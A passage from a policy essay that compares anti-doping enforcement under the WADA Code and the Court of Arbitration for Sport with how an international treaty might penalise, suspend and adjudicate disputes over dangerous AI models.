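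WADA fixes the length of most bans within narrow limits. It argues in a comment on the Code that two athletes from the same country who test positive for the same substance in similar circumstances should not receive different bans because they play different sports. It also warns that flexibility has allowed some organisations to be too lenient with dopers. Those enforcing a treaty would face the same temptation, since a powerful government could bargain for a light penalty, much as Anthropic and the US government negotiated an end to the Fable 5 dispute.

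The Code also tries to undo doping's effect on the competition. An athlete who tests positive at an event automatically loses that result, along with any medal, points and prize money. Sports bodies normally also cancel later results up to the start of the suspension, and should make reasonable efforts to pass recovered prize money to the athletes who deserved it. These measures correct the record and the suspension keeps the doper out of the sport for a while, though other athletes still miss their moment on the podium.

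A ban on an AI model cannot correct the record in this way, because taking the model off the market does not erase a weapon design that someone has already obtained from it. A regulator could recover the developer's revenue, the closest equivalent to prize money, and spend it on defence against the attacks the model made easier, but the danger would remain.

The length of the ban is also hard to justify. At the current rate of progress, a four-year ban would effectively be permanent for the model, and competitors might offer the same ability long before it ended. It would make more sense to restrict a model until its developer met stated conditions, such as passing a test of the model's safeguards.

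A mistaken ban would also be hard to repair. Under the Code, time an athlete spends provisionally suspended counts towards the final ban. If a panel later cleared a developer, there would be no final ban to deduct the lost months from, and the developer could only ask for compensation.

Better tests would reduce mistaken bans but would not make harm reversible. Fixed penalties are more promising for procedural offences, such as refusing an inspection or substituting a weaker model, because these offences are similar from case to case and a published scale would leave less room for political bargaining.

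### A tribunal with the last word

The main benefit of sending all international doping appeals to CAS is consistent rulings, so an athlete can't be banned in one country and cleared in another. CAS also provides an outside check on WADA. Walsh and colleagues list five roles for WADA, including writing the rules, checking compliance, bringing appeals and making some decisions itself. An AI inspectorate with that many powers would need an outside check just as much.

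Even in sport, CAS awards are less final than they were. *Once Upon a Time in RFC Seraing*, in the American Review of International Arbitration, recounts how FIFA, which governs world football, punished a Belgian club over agreements with an investment fund. The club lost at CAS and in the Swiss courts, then continued its case in Belgium. In August 2025, the European Union's highest court ruled in the club's favour on the main point. Wolters Kluwer's *Res judicata and “Effective Judicial Review” in (Sports) Arbitration* explains that when a dispute concerns sport as an economic activity in the EU, a CAS award cannot count as settled unless a court in a member state has checked it against EU public policy.

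According to White & Case's *Court of Justice of the European Union delivers ruling*, the judges accepted that compulsory arbitration may be legitimate for purposes such as settling disputes uniformly, provided courts can review the result. A similar tribunal could therefore hear disputes between AI developers and an inspectorate, with review by ordinary courts. Most companies could not afford to leave the American or European market to avoid it. A government that loses, however, can withdraw, and better test methods would not prevent this.

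A final ruling would also suit AI badly because a model correctly found to be below a threshold can cross it later, when someone builds better tools. Barrett and colleagues recommend that every safety case state how long it remains valid and what would invalidate it, and a tribunal's ruling should do the same. Once tests are mature, a panel could rule definitively on how a model scored under a given protocol on a given date, while leaving open how dangerous the model is now.

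A treaty would also have to give countries exposed to an AI model the right to appeal a decision clearing it. Under the Code, athletes who would move up if a rival were disqualified cannot appeal the rival's acquittal. If a panel wrongly cleared a model, the developer and its government would have no reason to appeal, but the exposed countries would.
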